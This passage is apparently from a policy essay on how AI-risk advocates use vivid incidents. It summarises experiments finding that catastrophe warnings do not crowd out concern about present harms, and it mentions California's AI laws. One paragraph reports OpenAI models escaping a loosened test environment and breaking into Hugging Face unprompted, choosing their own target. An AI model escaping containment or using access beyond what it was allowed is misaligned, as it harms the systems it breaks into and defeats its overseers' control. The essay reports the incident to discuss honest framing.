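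Another objection is that using vivid cases manipulates people. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that Adam Raine's death may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, yet they recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be." A rare death can still justify a rule, and a family can honestly describe what happened to their child, but advocates are being dishonest if they rely on the audience overestimating how common such deaths are.

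The Hugging Face breach can likewise be described honestly or misleadingly. OpenAI's models got out of a restricted environment and broke into another company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had reduced the usual restrictions for the test, and leaving that out makes the models seem harder to contain than the event showed. It would also be misleading to mention only the reduced restrictions, because the models discovered a new flaw and chose their own target. An honest account includes all of this, along with the limited damage. Advocates can check themselves by asking whether their audience would still support the proposal after hearing the omitted facts.

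Exaggeration can also backfire. Conservatives in the first Engagious round tended to dismiss warnings of catastrophe as fearmongering. Advocates caught overstating one incident may find it harder to persuade people about the next. A strong reaction could lead to bans on useful products, as the backlash against driverless cars might have done.

Opponents of regulation can also use stories, such as one about a patient whose illness a chatbot recognized, or one about China overtaking a country that slowed down. The senators at the September hearing disagreed about that danger. Companies can even use the same event as their critics. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) observes that OpenAI turned a major security failure into publicity, while agreeing that the danger is real. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits, and participants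 found many of the claims unconvincing, though a better script might persuade more of them. If each side competes only to tell the most frightening or hopeful story, the side with more money to spread its stories has an advantage.

Refusing to mention real victims would not solve this, because the other side would go on telling its own stories. Requiring companies to report incidents would help more, because both sides would have the same facts and companies could no longer decide which incidents the public hears about. Advocates could also draw attention to incidents like the Mexican break-ins without waiting for a company to publicize them. Waiting for an event is a poor strategy anyway, because the first clear example could be the catastrophe itself.

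### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics have long argued that talk of AI ending humanity distracts people from harms that are already happening. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, calls that talk speculative and asks for immediate action on job losses, bias and concentrated computing power. It relies partly on the claim that AI had not yet shown the behavior people feared, which was easier to defend before the breach of July 2026. But even if the danger is real, talking about it could still distract people from present harms.

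*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were or how serious they would be.

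The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
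| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Crowding out would make these numbers negative, but only one is. That drop just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The only clearly significant change was the increase in Study 1. Participants also still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

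The experiments measured people's reactions immediately after they read a few headlines. They can't rule out that years of news coverage have a different effect, or that politicians and funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem when they take up another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers institutions as well as individuals and finds the claim that discussing catastrophe distracts from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to present harms held steady or grew as discussion of catastrophe increased. Attention to both could have grown because AI became more important, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

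Newer research adds little on this question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured belief in catastrophe among people at a Harvard talk but didn't ask about present harms, so it couldn't detect whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about those harms. No known experiment tests the reverse, whether stories about chatbots and children draw attention away from catastrophe, although Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy depends on this not happening.

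In 2025, California's legislature passed one law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and another on companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed the first on September 29 and the second two weeks later. The laws began as separate bills with different sponsors, and neither bill's passage depended on the other's.
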